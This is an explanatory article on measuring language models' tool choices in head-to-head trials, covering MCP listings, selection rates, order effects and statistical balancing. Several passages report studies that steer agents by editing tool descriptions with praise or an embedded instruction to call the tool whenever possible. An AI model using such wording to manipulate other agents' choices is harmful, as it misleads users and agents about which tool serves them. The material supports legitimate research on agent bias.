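# Measuring which tool a language model picks: head-to-head trials and selection rates

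## What is a head-to-head tool trial?

In a head-to-head tool trial, an experimenter gives a language model one request and two or more tools that could serve it, and records which tool the model calls. A tool's selection rate is the share of trials, over many repetitions, in which the model picks it. This measurement has become useful because language models now do much of their work through outside software, and for most jobs there are several competing tools.

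### How a model calls a tool

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot look up tomorrow's weather or send an email. To do these things it needs a tool, which is an outside function that the model can request by name and that an ordinary program then runs. The model's input does not include the function's code. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that the common systems for tool use all give the model the same information about a tool: a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. Together these make up the tool's listing.

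Developers now usually connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Under MCP, a developer publishes a server, a program that offers one or more tools. The user's application gets the tool listings from each connected server and adds them to the model's prompt along with the user's request. The model then writes a call, which consists of a tool's name and a value for each input. The application passes the call to the server, which runs the function, and the result goes back to the model. The model then either answers the user or makes another call. An example listing in the Model Context Protocol documentation contains the name get_weather, a one-line description and a text input for the location. If a user asked about the weather in Lisbon, the model would write the name get_weather and the value "Lisbon".

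Tool names need only be unique within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search". The Model Context Protocol specification advises applications that combine servers to distinguish such tools, for instance by prefixing the name with a server identifier. That identifier is then part of the model's input when it chooses a tool.

### Why many tools compete for one job

Anyone can publish an MCP server. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected 124,267 distinct servers from 17 online marketplaces and sorted their tools by what they do. For example, 18 tools, all from different servers, send an email through Gmail. Of the tools they sorted, 98.5% share a category with at least one other tool, and 74.1% with at least 20. These figures somewhat overstate the competition, because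 only 85% of the same-category pairs in a sample were comparable. Nearly a quarter of the categories contain only one tool.

Many published servers also do not work. The protocol's official registry, a public directory of servers, grew from 16,548 entries to 24,135 between 14 July and 22 August 2026, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026). Afsar drew 400 locally installed servers at random and tried to launch each one once, without repairs; 37.5% did not start. Among those that ran, no two tools from different servers had nearly the same text in their listings. Rival tools may do the same job, but their developers describe it in different words, which the model can use to choose between them.

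An application cannot fit a million tool listings into one prompt. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, in which a search step draws up a short list of relevant tools and the model picks from it. A head-to-head trial tests only the model's pick. A tool that the search step never finds gets no calls, however well it does in trials.

Several groups want to know which tool a model picks. Providers who charge per request earn money each time a model calls their tool, so they want to know their share against particular rivals. Registry operators need to know whether the wording or order of their entries diverts traffic. Developers of agents, the programs in which a model acts through tools, worry that a model may keep calling a slow or unreliable service and run up the bill. Researchers on bias ask how far the picks depart from an even split among equally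 good tools. Head-to-head trials serve all these groups, and the design dates to the 1920s, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to build a scale from judgments of two things at a time. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that most analysts of such data still use, which gives each option a single strength.

Later researchers have compared the work of language models and have also used language models as judges. In *DSArena* (2026), people compare two data analyses by different AI agents, shown in random positions with the agents' names hidden, and the study records each vote as a 1 or a 0. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, choosing between two ways of running a hospital emergency department. In a tool trial, the model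 is also the judge, but it chooses between tools.

### One trial, step by step

Suppose the request is "Will it rain in Lisbon in the next two days?" and the prompt contains these two listings:

```
name:         norvane_forecast
description:  Gives the daily weather forecast for a place.
inputs:       location (text), days (whole number)

name:         calder_forecast
description:  A world-class weather forecast tool. Gives the
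              daily weather forecast for a place.
inputs:       location (text), days (whole number)
```

The second tool is the target, because the experimenter wants to know how often the model picks it, and the first is its rival. The tools are functionally equivalent, meaning that both can answer the request equally well. They differ in their made-up names and in one sentence of praise. That sentence was used in *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), which reports about 22,000 trials testing whether sales language changes the choices of two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini.

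Wang sent each prompt with a setting that forces the model to call a tool, which is called forced choice. The reply gives the tool's name first, then the inputs. The trial scores 1 if the name is calder_forecast and 0 if it is norvane_forecast. Only the name affects the score, so neither tool has to run or even exist. Wang could therefore cut replies off at 64 tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) and still record every pick, although some replies ended partway through the inputs. Wang then repeated the trial with the listings swapped, because a model may favour a slot (a place in the list) regardless of which tool is in it.

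Other trials do not require the model to pick exactly one tool. Blankenstein and colleagues had the model reason briefly and then make at most one call, so a trial could end with no pick. Faghih and colleagues let it call both tools, and counted a tool as used only if its inputs were right. In one of their comparisons, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 55.0% of cases and the original in 46.5%. It used at least one of the two correctly in 78.7%, so it must have used both correctly in about 23%. The rates for the two tools add up to more than 100%, whereas forced-choice rates divide a single total between the tools, so a selection rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

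### Longer lists, and tests of correctness

The Lisbon example is a pairwise trial. A multi-way trial puts three or more tools in the prompt. Blankenstein and colleagues built ten groups of five equivalent tools, with 100 requests for each group. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also used groups of five, made up of real MCP servers, and rewrote the description of one server in each group to a higher standard. The server with the rewritten description received 72% of the picks on average.

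In a forced-choice pair, the target's share also determines the rival's, because the model must pick one of the two. But comparing the 18 Gmail tools this way would take 153 pairs, each run in both orders. A multi-way trial covers all 18 together and looks more like the list an agent sees in use. Its results are harder to interpret, because a tool with a low share may be generally unattractive or may just have one very strong competitor. Whether results from pairs predict choices from a longer list has to be tested.

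Both formats measure which tool the model picks, not whether the choice is correct, but they can reuse test cases from benchmarks that measure correctness. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, has test cases with one request and one suitable tool, and tests whether the model calls that tool properly. Faghih and colleagues turned such cases into choices by adding a second tool with the same inputs and an edited description. When a benchmark offers several tools, it designates one as right, and the model can fail in the two ways that Wang and colleagues define, by calling no tool although the right one is available or by calling a wrong one. The second error cannot occur when the tools are functionally equivalent, so a model could send every call to a single provider and still get a perfect score for correctness.

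If one of the tools cannot do the job, the trial becomes a test of correctness. Wang's materials include a request for a forecast for Nairobi, with one tool that covers only the United States and another that covers the world. The share of picks going to the first tool is then an error rate. When a tool's coverage or language did not fit the request, neither of Wang's two main models ever picked it.

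### Selection rate, chance share, odds and log-odds

Say the Lisbon trial runs 40 times, half in each order, and the model picks the target 30 times. The target's selection rate is 30/40, or 75%. The chance share is the rate each tool would get if the model picked each tool equally often. It equals one divided by the number of tools, here 50%. The target's odds are its picks divided by its non-picks, 30/10, or 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about 1.10. The rival's odds are 1/3 and its log-odds are about −1.10. An even split would give both tools odds of 1 and log-odds of 0.

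Percentages are easier to grasp than odds, but near 0 and 100 even a large change in odds moves them only slightly. In Wang's study, combining four kinds of praise raised the target's selection rate from 47% to 90% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 53% to 96% for GPT-5.4-nano. Both gains are about 43 percentage points, but Wang calculates that praise multiplied the odds by about 10 for mini (uncertainty range 6 to 21) and about 23 for nano (14 to 48). The choice of scale can therefore affect how the models compare, though the ranges overlap, so the data do not establish that nano is more susceptible.

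Odds also help compare results from lists of different lengths. The 72% that Wang and colleagues report comes from a list of five tools, where uniform random picks would give each tool a 20% share, or odds of 0.25. A 72% share gives odds of about 2.6, roughly ten times as high. In a pair, a tool would need a share of about 91% to exceed chance odds by the same factor.

### Why the same prompt can give different picks

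A model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them, so a low temperature widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens and a high one narrows them.

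If a single token decides between two tools, temperature T raises the target's odds at temperature 1 to the power 1/T. Odds of 3 at temperature 1 (a selection rate of 75%) become 9 at temperature 0.5 (90%) and about 1.7 at temperature 2 (63%). At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the target in this example wins every time. Blankenstein and colleagues worked mostly at 0.5 and found that higher temperatures weakened the models' preferences only modestly. This is expected where a preference is extreme, since odds of 1,000 at temperature 1 are still about 32 at temperature 2.

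Temperature 0 removes the deliberate randomness but does not guarantee identical replies. A company that serves a model to many customers processes their requests in batches, and small rounding differences between batches can change the outcome of a close choice. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), a study of how agents favour items by source, therefore reports both its temperature setting and a check of whether the models that anyone can download repeated their responses when temperature and random seed were fixed. Variation between runs can be large. Afsar cites an audit of tool-calling benchmarks in which scores from repeated runs of one setup spanned 18.9 points.

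### What the trials estimate

For a given temperature, the quantity behind a single trial is the probability

P(target | model version, system prompt, request, listings, order)

where the system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model. The listings in this expression are those of all the tools on offer. Wang and colleagues write the probability of a pick as depending on the request and on the tool's own listing, which leaves the rivals out. That is a real omission, because Blankenstein and colleagues found that the make-up of the list shaped selection more than its length did. A tool has no selection rate of its own, only a rate against particular competitors.

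Other conditions also affect which tool a model picks. Blankenstein and colleagues saw unusually large swings in one DeepSeek model's picks, which vanished when they repeated the runs. They had been calling an address that always serves the latest version, and concluded that DeepSeek had replaced the model partway through. When they reworded the system prompt in other runs, the models favoured different tools. The MCP specification advises servers to return their tools in the same order every time, so an agent in use may be given only one of the orders that an experimenter averages over.

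Published rates are nearly always averages over some of these conditions, and the averaging affects what they mean. Wang's 53% for GPT-5.4-nano without praise pools 11 kinds of task, up to 20 wordings of the listings for each, and both orders, all at temperature 0. At that temperature the model gives more or less the same answer every time it receives a given prompt, so the 53% measures how often it picks the target across different prompts, not how often it would if sent the same prompt repeatedly. Blankenstein and colleagues used 100 requests in five orders at temperature 0.5, so their rates combine differences between prompts with chance variation within each prompt.

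## How are competing tools made comparable?

A model that picks one weather tool over another in 75% of trials may be responding to the wording of the listings, to a name that appeared in its training data, or to a real difference in what the tools can do. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs functionally equivalent tools that differ only in known ways. Researchers define functional equivalence differently. Wang and colleagues use the strictest definition, which counts two tools as equivalent if the same code runs behind different descriptions. Forecast services from two rival companies would not meet it. Blankenstein and colleagues require only that every tool in a group can solve the request. This looser equivalence depends on the request, since two translation services may both handle a French sentence while only one handles Welsh.

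Experimenters have got equivalent tools by copying one tool and editing the copy, by collecting real tools that do the same job, and by writing both tools' listings from prepared parts. Tighter control over the listings makes it easier to tell what caused the model's pick, but makes the trial less like the choice an agent faces in a real marketplace.

### Copying a tool and editing its description

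Faghih and colleagues took 258 items from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and paired each tool with an edited copy of itself. They added the digits 1 and 2 to the names so the model could refer to each version. Running every pair in both orders gave 516 cases. They then expanded the comparison to 1,316 cases and ten models. The published version, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers 17 models.

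Some edits add a fixed sentence, such as one that describes the tool as "the most effective function for this purpose" and includes an instruction to call it whenever possible. Other added sentences claim the tool is actively maintained or give an example of its use. For edits that change the whole text, GPT-4o rewrote the description.

In this design, both copies of a tool accept the same inputs and stand for the same function, so a difference in how often the model picks them cannot reflect a difference in what they can do. The design also takes little work to set up, because the benchmark supplies the requests and the correct inputs.

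The design does not control for everything an edit changes. An added sentence makes a description longer as well as more assertive, and a GPT-4o rewrite can change length, vocabulary and the order of information at once. If the edited copy wins, the experimenter knows that the edit worked but not which change was responsible. Some edits also give the model a reason to choose the edited copy. The claim that a tool is actively maintained is invented here, but a model that takes listings at face value could sensibly act on it. The pairs are also unusual, since Afsar found no such nearly identical tools on different servers.

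### Collecting real tools that do the same job

Blankenstein and colleagues used listings that developers had written for their own products, taken from the catalogue of ToolLLM, an earlier benchmark with tools in 49 categories from the commercial marketplace RapidAPI. They put each tool's name and description through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Then they chose seed tools for common tasks, such as translation and weather forecasting, and retrieved the tools whose numbers were closest to each seed's.

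GPT-4 read each group of candidates and flagged any tool that could not do the same task as the rest. Flagged tools were removed, and the check was repeated until GPT-4 flagged none or a set number of rounds had passed. Groups with more than three members were kept and refined by hand into the final ten.

GPT-4 also wrote the requests, ten at a time. The authors gave it the listings for a whole group of tools and told it to write requests that every tool in the group could satisfy, with realistic values such as a city name. Where the drafts favoured one provider's features, the authors switched to templates with blanks, such as a request for the latest headlines on some topic from some country. They then read all 1,000 requests and removed those that favoured a provider.

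These groups are much closer to a real marketplace than edited copies are, but the tools in a group differ in name, description and inputs. A difference in inputs alone can greatly change how often a model picks a tool, even when the tools look interchangeable to a person. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined the listings of 367,174 MCP tools and found 169 named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of inputs. In pairwise trials with models from five companies, they changed the name of a single input. Against a rival that called its address field `to`, a tool received only 1–10% of the picks when its own field was called `recipient_id` and 35–51% when it was called `receiver`.

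In *BiasBusters*, scrambling parameters had the least effect of all the changes to the listings. Both results can hold because Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text that explains each input, whereas Li and colleagues changed the names and grouping of the inputs themselves.

The requests may also make the competition uneven. GPT-4 wrote them after reading the listings, so it may have borrowed more phrasing from one listing than from another. A reviewer will notice a brand name but may well miss shared phrasing. This borrowing could affect selection rates, since the best predictor Blankenstein and colleagues found was the similarity in meaning between the requests and a tool's description, although the correlation was at most 0.41 in the three models they tabulate. The neighbour search may have had the opposite effect, because it groups tools with similar wording. The tools in each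 group may therefore be more alike than rivals in a marketplace usually are, which would weaken the measured preferences.

### Assembling listings from blocks

Wang gave both tools' descriptions the same functional core, which in the weather task covers what the tool retrieves, which inputs it takes and what it returns. Wang could add to either description a praise phrase, a checkable specification ("Forecast grid resolution 9 km"), or neutral filler such as "This entry is listed by the directory." There were four kinds of praise: superlatives, popularity, endorsement by experts, and promises of good outcomes. Wang tested descriptions with no praise, with each kind alone and with all four together, and ran each of these six levels with and without a specification.

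The filler evens out the length of the descriptions, so that the effect of praise isn't confused with the effect of length. A script also checked that no praise phrase contained a number, a unit or a word about capability. Wang's earlier exploratory trials had no such controls, and their sales text included words like "fastest". Promises of good outcomes were the second most effective kind of praise in those trials but the least effective in the controlled study. Wang suggests that the earlier phrases worked because of their capability words. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because the two sets of trials also used different models and tasks.

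Whether length needed controlling is less clear. Across the 50 tools in *BiasBusters*, the length of the name and description had almost no correlation with selection rate (0.04 to 0.10 in three models), although with so few tools a correlation below about 0.28 is hard to distinguish from zero. Matching length also requires more filler in the unpraised description, so the trial compares praise with dull sentences about a directory. If those sentences make a model less likely to pick the tool, the measured effect of praise will be too large. Wang did not match length in the trials where the praised tool was worse for the task, so the praise also made the listing longer in those trials.

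Li and colleagues combined this kind of control with wording based on real listings. For each of five tasks, such as sending an email or opening a pull request on GitHub, they varied one field at a time (the server name, the tool name, the description or the inputs). They took the alternative names and input formats from forms that published tools use. Whenever they varied another field, they used the brief description, which did not explain the inputs. An input's name may therefore have influenced the model's choice more than it would beside a description that explains what to enter.

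### Fixing the analysis in advance

An experimenter who can choose among many listings, tasks and calculations can unintentionally settle on the combination that gives the most striking result. Wang guarded against this by recording the hypotheses, listings and planned analysis before the main trials (preregistration). The project's own code repository holds the dated entry, with digital fingerprints of the files. A third-party registry would have provided stronger evidence, because a repository's owner can rewrite its history.

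Wang's second amendment to the plan, written before any main data came in, gave the main role to the two small OpenAI models, which the original plan had used only to check whether the results generalised. It also added three sanity checks to test whether the set-up can detect an effect that ought to be there. Two reuse edits from Faghih and colleagues, namely the assertive sentence and a combination of several edits. In the third, the target's listing includes the capability that the task needs and the rival's includes a worse one. A model passed if all three raised the target's share by more than chance could explain. Both models passed easily, with rises of 38 to 50 points, when the largest possible rise from an even split is about 50. The descriptions therefore affected the models' choices, and a failure to find some other effect would not mean that the trials were insensitive to wording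 in general.

The study covers 14 domains, or kinds of task. Wang used 11 for development and set aside three at random: code execution, data analysis and restaurant lookup. Wang kept these three sealed until the development results were on record, the analysis script matched its frozen version and both models had passed the sanity checks, then ran them once. This tested whether the findings depended on quirks of the development domains. The effect of stacked praise was smaller in the sealed domains but remained above 30 points in both models. However, Wang wrote the listings for all 14 domains from the same kinds of block, so the sealed domains test whether the findings extend to new tasks, but not to new styles of listing. To save money, Wang ran the praise trials for GPT-5.4-mini on only three development domains and two sealed ones.

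The plan also included two rules for excluding trials. The first removes trials in which a filler sentence describes how someone handles data, for example that the registry keeps the provider's contact details, because such a sentence is not neutral. This excludes about a quarter of the length-matched trials. The second removes praise phrases that outside raters, who do not know the results, judge to be checkable claims. The raters have not finished, so Wang labels all the preregistered results provisional. Keeping every phrase and every filler sentence does not change the verdicts, and it changes the effect of stacked praise by only about a point in each model. That is reassuring about the first rule, but nobody yet knows how many phrases the second will remove.

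### Names as a hidden cue

A model identifies the tool it picks by name, so two tools in one prompt need different names, even if their descriptions and inputs are identical. Each study handled this difference in its own way.

| Study | What differs between the tools | Names | Calls per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | One copy's description | The same name plus 1 or 2 | Both tools allowed |
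| Blankenstein and colleagues | The whole listing | Real product names | At most one |
| Wang | Chosen blocks of the description | Made-up pairs, swapped between target and rival | Exactly one |
| Li and colleagues | One field | Shared names plus two random letters, unless a name is under test | At most one |

If digits are used to label the copies of a tool, a model may favour the one numbered 1. This effect is confounded with the effect of the edit if the digit stays with the edited copy, and with the effect of list position if the digit stays with the slot. It can only be detected by swapping the digits separately from the edit and the list order.

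Wang made such a swap with whole names. Each domain has 20 variants of the listings, and the target tool gets the first name of its pair in half of them. In the Lisbon example, the praise would appear under calder_forecast in ten variants and under norvane_forecast in the other ten. A preference for one name then makes results vary more between variants but cancels out in the average.

Real product names can also influence the choice through what the model learned about the products in training. Blankenstein and colleagues tested this by further training a small Qwen model on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection service. The model's selection rate for that service rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. The training text repeated the service's description as well as its name, so the name alone may not explain the rise. Still, a widely discussed product could gain in the same way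 from ordinary web text.

To isolate the effect of names, the same authors replaced them with random 20-character strings or shuffled them among the tools in a group. This changed the picks less than scrambling the descriptions did, and in no consistent direction. Li and colleagues likewise found that names had a weaker and less consistent effect than inputs. Names are a smaller problem than descriptions in these tests, but swapping them is easy and removes doubt about whether they influenced the picks.

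### Declining, calling twice and reasoning first

Forced choice yields a pick in every trial, but it also makes a model pick a tool when it would otherwise have answered from memory or asked the user for a missing detail. How much this matters depends on the task. Li and colleagues left their models free to decline and excluded the trials in which a request failed or the model called no tool. These never exceeded 1.3% for any model and task, so forcing a call could have changed very little. A language model cannot do their tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order, by itself. Some of the groups in *BiasBusters* cover tasks that a model can usually do without a tool, such as naming the language of a sentence or judging its sentiment, and there the freedom to decline could affect many more trials.

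Forced choice can also change what an effect means. The assertive sentence from Faghih and colleagues is an instruction to call the tool whenever possible. In a free trial, it might add calls where the model would otherwise have made none, without taking any from the rival. Any extra calls in a forced pair would replace calls to the rival.

The number of calls allowed also affects the comparison. If a model may use both tools, experimenters can see whether it treats them as substitutes, because an edit may raise the target's use without changing the rival's. A limit of one call hides this but is more realistic for many tasks. For example, an agent that calls two email tools sends the message twice, though one that consults two weather services only wastes a little money.

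Blankenstein and colleagues asked for brief reasoning, which can settle the choice before the model names a tool, so sampling randomness can affect the choice during the reasoning. Li and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum, and this alone could make the two studies' results differ. In a preliminary look at the reasoning, Blankenstein and colleagues report that models often gave no explicit reason for choosing one tool over another. Wang planned to study reasoning traces, which required running a reasoning model locally, but did not carry out that part.

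### Is equivalence on paper equivalence in use?

Copied and assembled tools are equivalent because the experimenter defines them that way. For the real tools in *BiasBusters*, GPT-4 and the authors judged equivalence from the listings, and the published procedure does not include calling the tools and comparing their answers. Listings are an unreliable guide to how tools behave. Of the 10,831 MCP servers that Wang and colleagues examined, 3,449 gave wrong meanings for their inputs and 3,093 did not describe what they return. *From Language to Action* (2026), a study of how to recommend MCP servers to agents, warns that agents may pick tools that match a task in concept but fail when they run.

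Real tools may also differ in speed, price and accuracy. Listings usually don't show these differences, but a model may have learned about them in training. If it favours a well-known service because that service is more reliable, an experimenter who assumed the tools were equivalent will record the preference as bias.

Some results in *BiasBusters* suggest that its tools were not equally usable. To even out the picks, Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model list the tools that could do the job, then chose one at random and gave the main model only that tool. One weather tool still got fewer calls than the others, and they suspect that the main model had trouble using it correctly even when it was the only option. They also tested the smaller model on requests with eight candidate tools. When five of the eight could do the job, it listed all five in only 53.5% of cases, and all its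 errors were omissions. The omissions may be the smaller model's own mistakes, or some listings may have left it unclear whether the tool could do the job, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

Wang's exploratory trials show how hard it is to find equivalent tools by hand. One pair matched Box, a cloud storage service, with a server that stores files on the user's own computer, but the task asked for cloud storage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini picked Box every time, possibly just because it fit the request. Wang treats these pairs as weak evidence because the tools in them differ in both function and brand.

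The request can also favour one of two otherwise equal tools. Li and colleagues compared a GitHub tool that takes a repository's owner and name as separate inputs with one that takes a single combined input. All five models favoured the tool with separate inputs when the request gave the owner and name separately. When the request gave them as one path, that preference weakened in every model and reversed in one. In another test, the request asked for someone to be copied in on an email, and only one tool had an input for this. All five models picked that tool, even when it was listed second.

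The recipient_id result can be read similarly. Li and colleagues suggest that the name signals an internal identifier rather than an email address. If so, a model that has only an email address has some reason to avoid the tool, although the experimenters meant it to be equivalent. Researchers could test this by offering each tool alone with the same requests and checking whether the model fills in its inputs correctly. The Berkeley items that Faghih and colleagues started from already have that form.

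## How is the pull of a tool separated from the pull of its place in the list?

A model can call one of two equivalent tools far more often than the other because the prompt has to list one of them first. The simplest way to measure this effect is to offer the model two tools with the same description and the same inputs. Any difference in how often it picks each tool must then come from their positions in the list or from their names.

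Faghih and colleagues ran this control on benchmark requests. GPT-4.1 correctly used the first twin in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. It correctly used at least one in 81.0%, so it correctly used only the second in less than 1%. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, correctly used the first in 76.7% of cases and the second in none. The digits in the twins' names may explain part of the difference.

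Wang allowed only one call, swapped the names between the twins, and measured the order gap, which is the target's selection rate when listed first minus its rate when listed second. The gap was about 72 points for both GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, so the first slot received about 86% of the picks. In the sealed domains it was 65 points for nano but 35 for mini, so the gap can depend on the task even when nothing in the listings favors either tool.

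Models differ in which slot they favour. In Wang's exploratory trials with two neutral listings, o4-mini picked the first in 86% of trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 80%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 21%, an order gap of −59 points. An experimenter who always listed the target first would overstate its appeal to o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 and understate its appeal to Claude.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports order effects in a multi-step shopping task. Agents shop in a simulated online store with two product pages open in separate browser tabs. An agent reads one page, takes notes, switches to the other tab and then puts one product in the cart. When the products differed in price and rating, four of the 17 models showed a statistically significant order effect. When prices and ratings were equal, 13 did. Twelve of those 13 favoured the product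 they viewed second, by 14 to 51 points, while GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first by 93. Human shoppers, who saw only the unmatched products, showed a gap of 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

GPT-4o and o4-mini were tested in both studies. They strongly favoured the first listing in Wang's trials but favoured the second product viewed in the shop. The layout may explain the difference. The shopping agents started on the right-hand tab, so the product they viewed second was also first in the prompt's list of open tabs. The shopping trials therefore cannot separate a preference for the most recently viewed page from a preference for the first tab in the list.

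### Balancing the order

For a pair of tools, the usual remedy is to run every request in both orders. If the first slot adds a fixed amount to the target's result and the second subtracts the same amount, the average of the two results cancels the slot effect, and half their difference measures it. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies this arithmetic to language models that grade pairs of answers on a five-step scale, but warns that it can mislead near the ends of the scale. Selection rates have the same problem, because a slot can barely lower a rate near 0% or raise one near 100%.

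Swapping the order of two tools isolates the effect of position because it changes each tool's slot without changing the tool. It doesn't isolate the effect of wording, since a long description stays long in either slot. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), comparison data alone cannot separate a judge's preference for features such as length from the quality of the item that has them.

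Longer lists have many more orders, 120 for five tools. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) used a cheaper substitute called cyclic permutation, or rotation. The experimenter fixes one order and keeps moving the first item to the end until every item has led the list once:

```
A B C D E
B C D E A
C D E A B
D E A B C
E A B C D
```

Blankenstein and colleagues ran every request in all five rotations of the tool list, so each tool occupied each slot once per request. *BayesBench* (2026) proves that averaging over rotations removes the slot effect exactly if each slot adds a fixed amount to the probability of whatever option is in it.

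That condition can fail because rotation keeps each tool behind the same neighbour in most of the lists. In four of the five lists above, B comes directly after A. Suppose a model treats only A and B as suitable and always calls whichever comes first. Rotation would give A 80% of the picks and B 20%, although the model has no preference between them. Random orders would give each of the two 50% on average. Adding the same five lists in reverse would also correct the imbalance, but would double the number of trials.

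Blankenstein and colleagues compared rotation with random order for GPT-3.5 and found that no tool's selection rate changed by more than about ten percentage points. They conclude that the picks are robust to the method of shuffling and suggest that the small differences could be sampling noise. But ten points is half the 20% rate expected by chance in a list of five, and with 500 runs per group, noise would rarely change a given tool's rate that much. The comparison also covers only GPT-3.5, which is an old model.

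There is some evidence that models respond to how options are arranged relative to each other. In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023), using the worst option order for each question lowered accuracy far more than moving the right answer to any fixed slot. Part of that difference is expected, because a search for the worst order will find some bad orders by chance.

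Shuffling the list for each trial keeps a tool from always having the same neighbours, but each tool fills each position equally often only on average. In a small study, one tool may come first too often by chance. Running every possible order solves both problems if the list is short enough. *Hearing the Order* (2025), which studied models that answer questions about audio, found that a majority vote over all orders was more accurate than a vote over rotations. The extra votes may explain some of that gain.

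Rotation takes more runs as lists grow. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) covers lists of up to 160 options, for which a full rotation would take 160 runs per request. Most models' picks clustered near the start of these lists, even when the experimenters reversed the index numbers, so the clustering depends more on an option's place than on its number.

When tools are listed alphabetically, a tool's name determines its position. The benchmark *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), which tests agents that operate a computer, lists its tools this way. Shuffling them raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 20.5% to 22.7%, a difference small enough that chance may have contributed.

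### What an average over both orders hides

A balanced average combines requests on which the model picks the same tool in either order with requests on which it picks whichever tool is in a particular position. At temperature 0, the same prompt nearly always produces the same pick, so each request run in both orders falls into one of four types.

| Pick when the target is first | Pick when the target is second | Type | Share of requests |
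|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Target | Always the target | a |
| Rival | Rival | Always the rival | r |
| Target | Rival | Always the first slot | f |
| Rival | Target | Always the second slot | s |

The target's selection rate is a + f when it is listed first and a + s when it is listed second. Its average rate is therefore a + (f + s)/2, and its order gap is f − s. When the model chooses by position on a request, each tool gets one pick across the two orders, so these requests move the average towards 50%.

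Wang's figures for listings without praise show how much the average can conceal. GPT-5.4-nano picked the target in 76% of trials when it was first and 29% when it was second, for an average of about 52% and an order gap of 47 points. The share of requests on which nano always picked the target cannot exceed 29%, the lower of the two rates. It also cannot be less than 5%, because the two rates add up to 105% and at least 5% of requests must therefore count towards both. The extremes are quite different:

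| Type | Fewest firm picks of the target | Most firm picks of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Always the target | 5% | 29% |
| Always the rival | 0% | 24% |
| Always the first slot | 71% | 47% |
| Always the second slot | 24% | 0% |

Both columns produce rates of 76% and 29%. In the left column, order decides 95% of the requests, and nano rarely picks the same tool in both orders. In the right column, nano picks the same tool in both orders on more than half of the requests, and these picks are split fairly evenly between the tools. Wang ran each pair of listings in both orders, so the trial records can be used to check which column is closer to the truth. Studies need to publish the joint counts for the two orders, because readers cannot calculate them from an average and a gap.

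GPT-5.4-mini had a similar average without praise, 47%, but it picked the target in 86% of trials when the target was listed first and 8% when it was second, so order must have decided the pick on at least 78% of requests. The ambiguity shrinks when both rates are near 0% or 100%. With stacked praise (all four kinds together), nano picked the target in 94% of trials when the target was first and 98% when it was second, so it must have picked the target in both orders on 92–94% of requests.

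*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the same four types to reanalyse an experiment in which language models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, paper or film. Across 27 sets of trials, order decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Removing those items changed the model-written text's share of picks by about 15 percentage points on average and 42 at most.

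The order gap can be small even when order decides many choices, because requests where the model picks whichever tool is listed first offset those where it picks whichever is listed second. *BayesJudge* (2026) includes counts for language models that compared pairs of summaries in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the summary shown first in both orders on 38 pairs, and the one shown second in both orders on 68. Order decided its verdicts on 106 pairs, but the two counts differ by only 30. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were 1 and 794, so almost nothing cancelled out.

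At higher temperatures, random variation can look like an order effect. If a model picked between two tools at random, it would choose the first position in both orders for a quarter of requests and the second position in both orders for another quarter, so order would appear to decide half of them. Experimenters can check for this by repeating each order several times and counting how often the pick changes. A model's preference for a position can also vary between runs. Żatuchin found that in two runs of the same GPT-3.5 comparison on the same day, the model chose the first text 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other.

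### Adding an order term

An analyst can also estimate the pull of the tool and the pull of the slot together. In 1977 the statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added an order term to the Bradley-Terry model. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply the extended model to language models that judge pairs of answers. For tools, it reads:

log-odds of picking the target = target's strength − rival's strength + b, if the target is first

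log-odds of picking the target = target's strength − rival's strength − b, if the target is second

A positive b means the model favours the first slot, and a negative b the second. For nano without praise, the rates of 76% and 29% correspond to log-odds of 1.15 and −0.90. Half their sum, 0.13, is the difference in strength, and half their difference, 1.02, is b. With b set to zero, nano would pick the target 53% of the time, almost the same as the plain average of the two rates.

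The two methods give different results when one tool is clearly stronger. Suppose a target would receive 75% of the picks if slots had no effect. Its average over both orders would be 71% with nano's b and 61% with mini's b of 2.13. The same preference would look much weaker in mini only because the slot affects mini's picks more.

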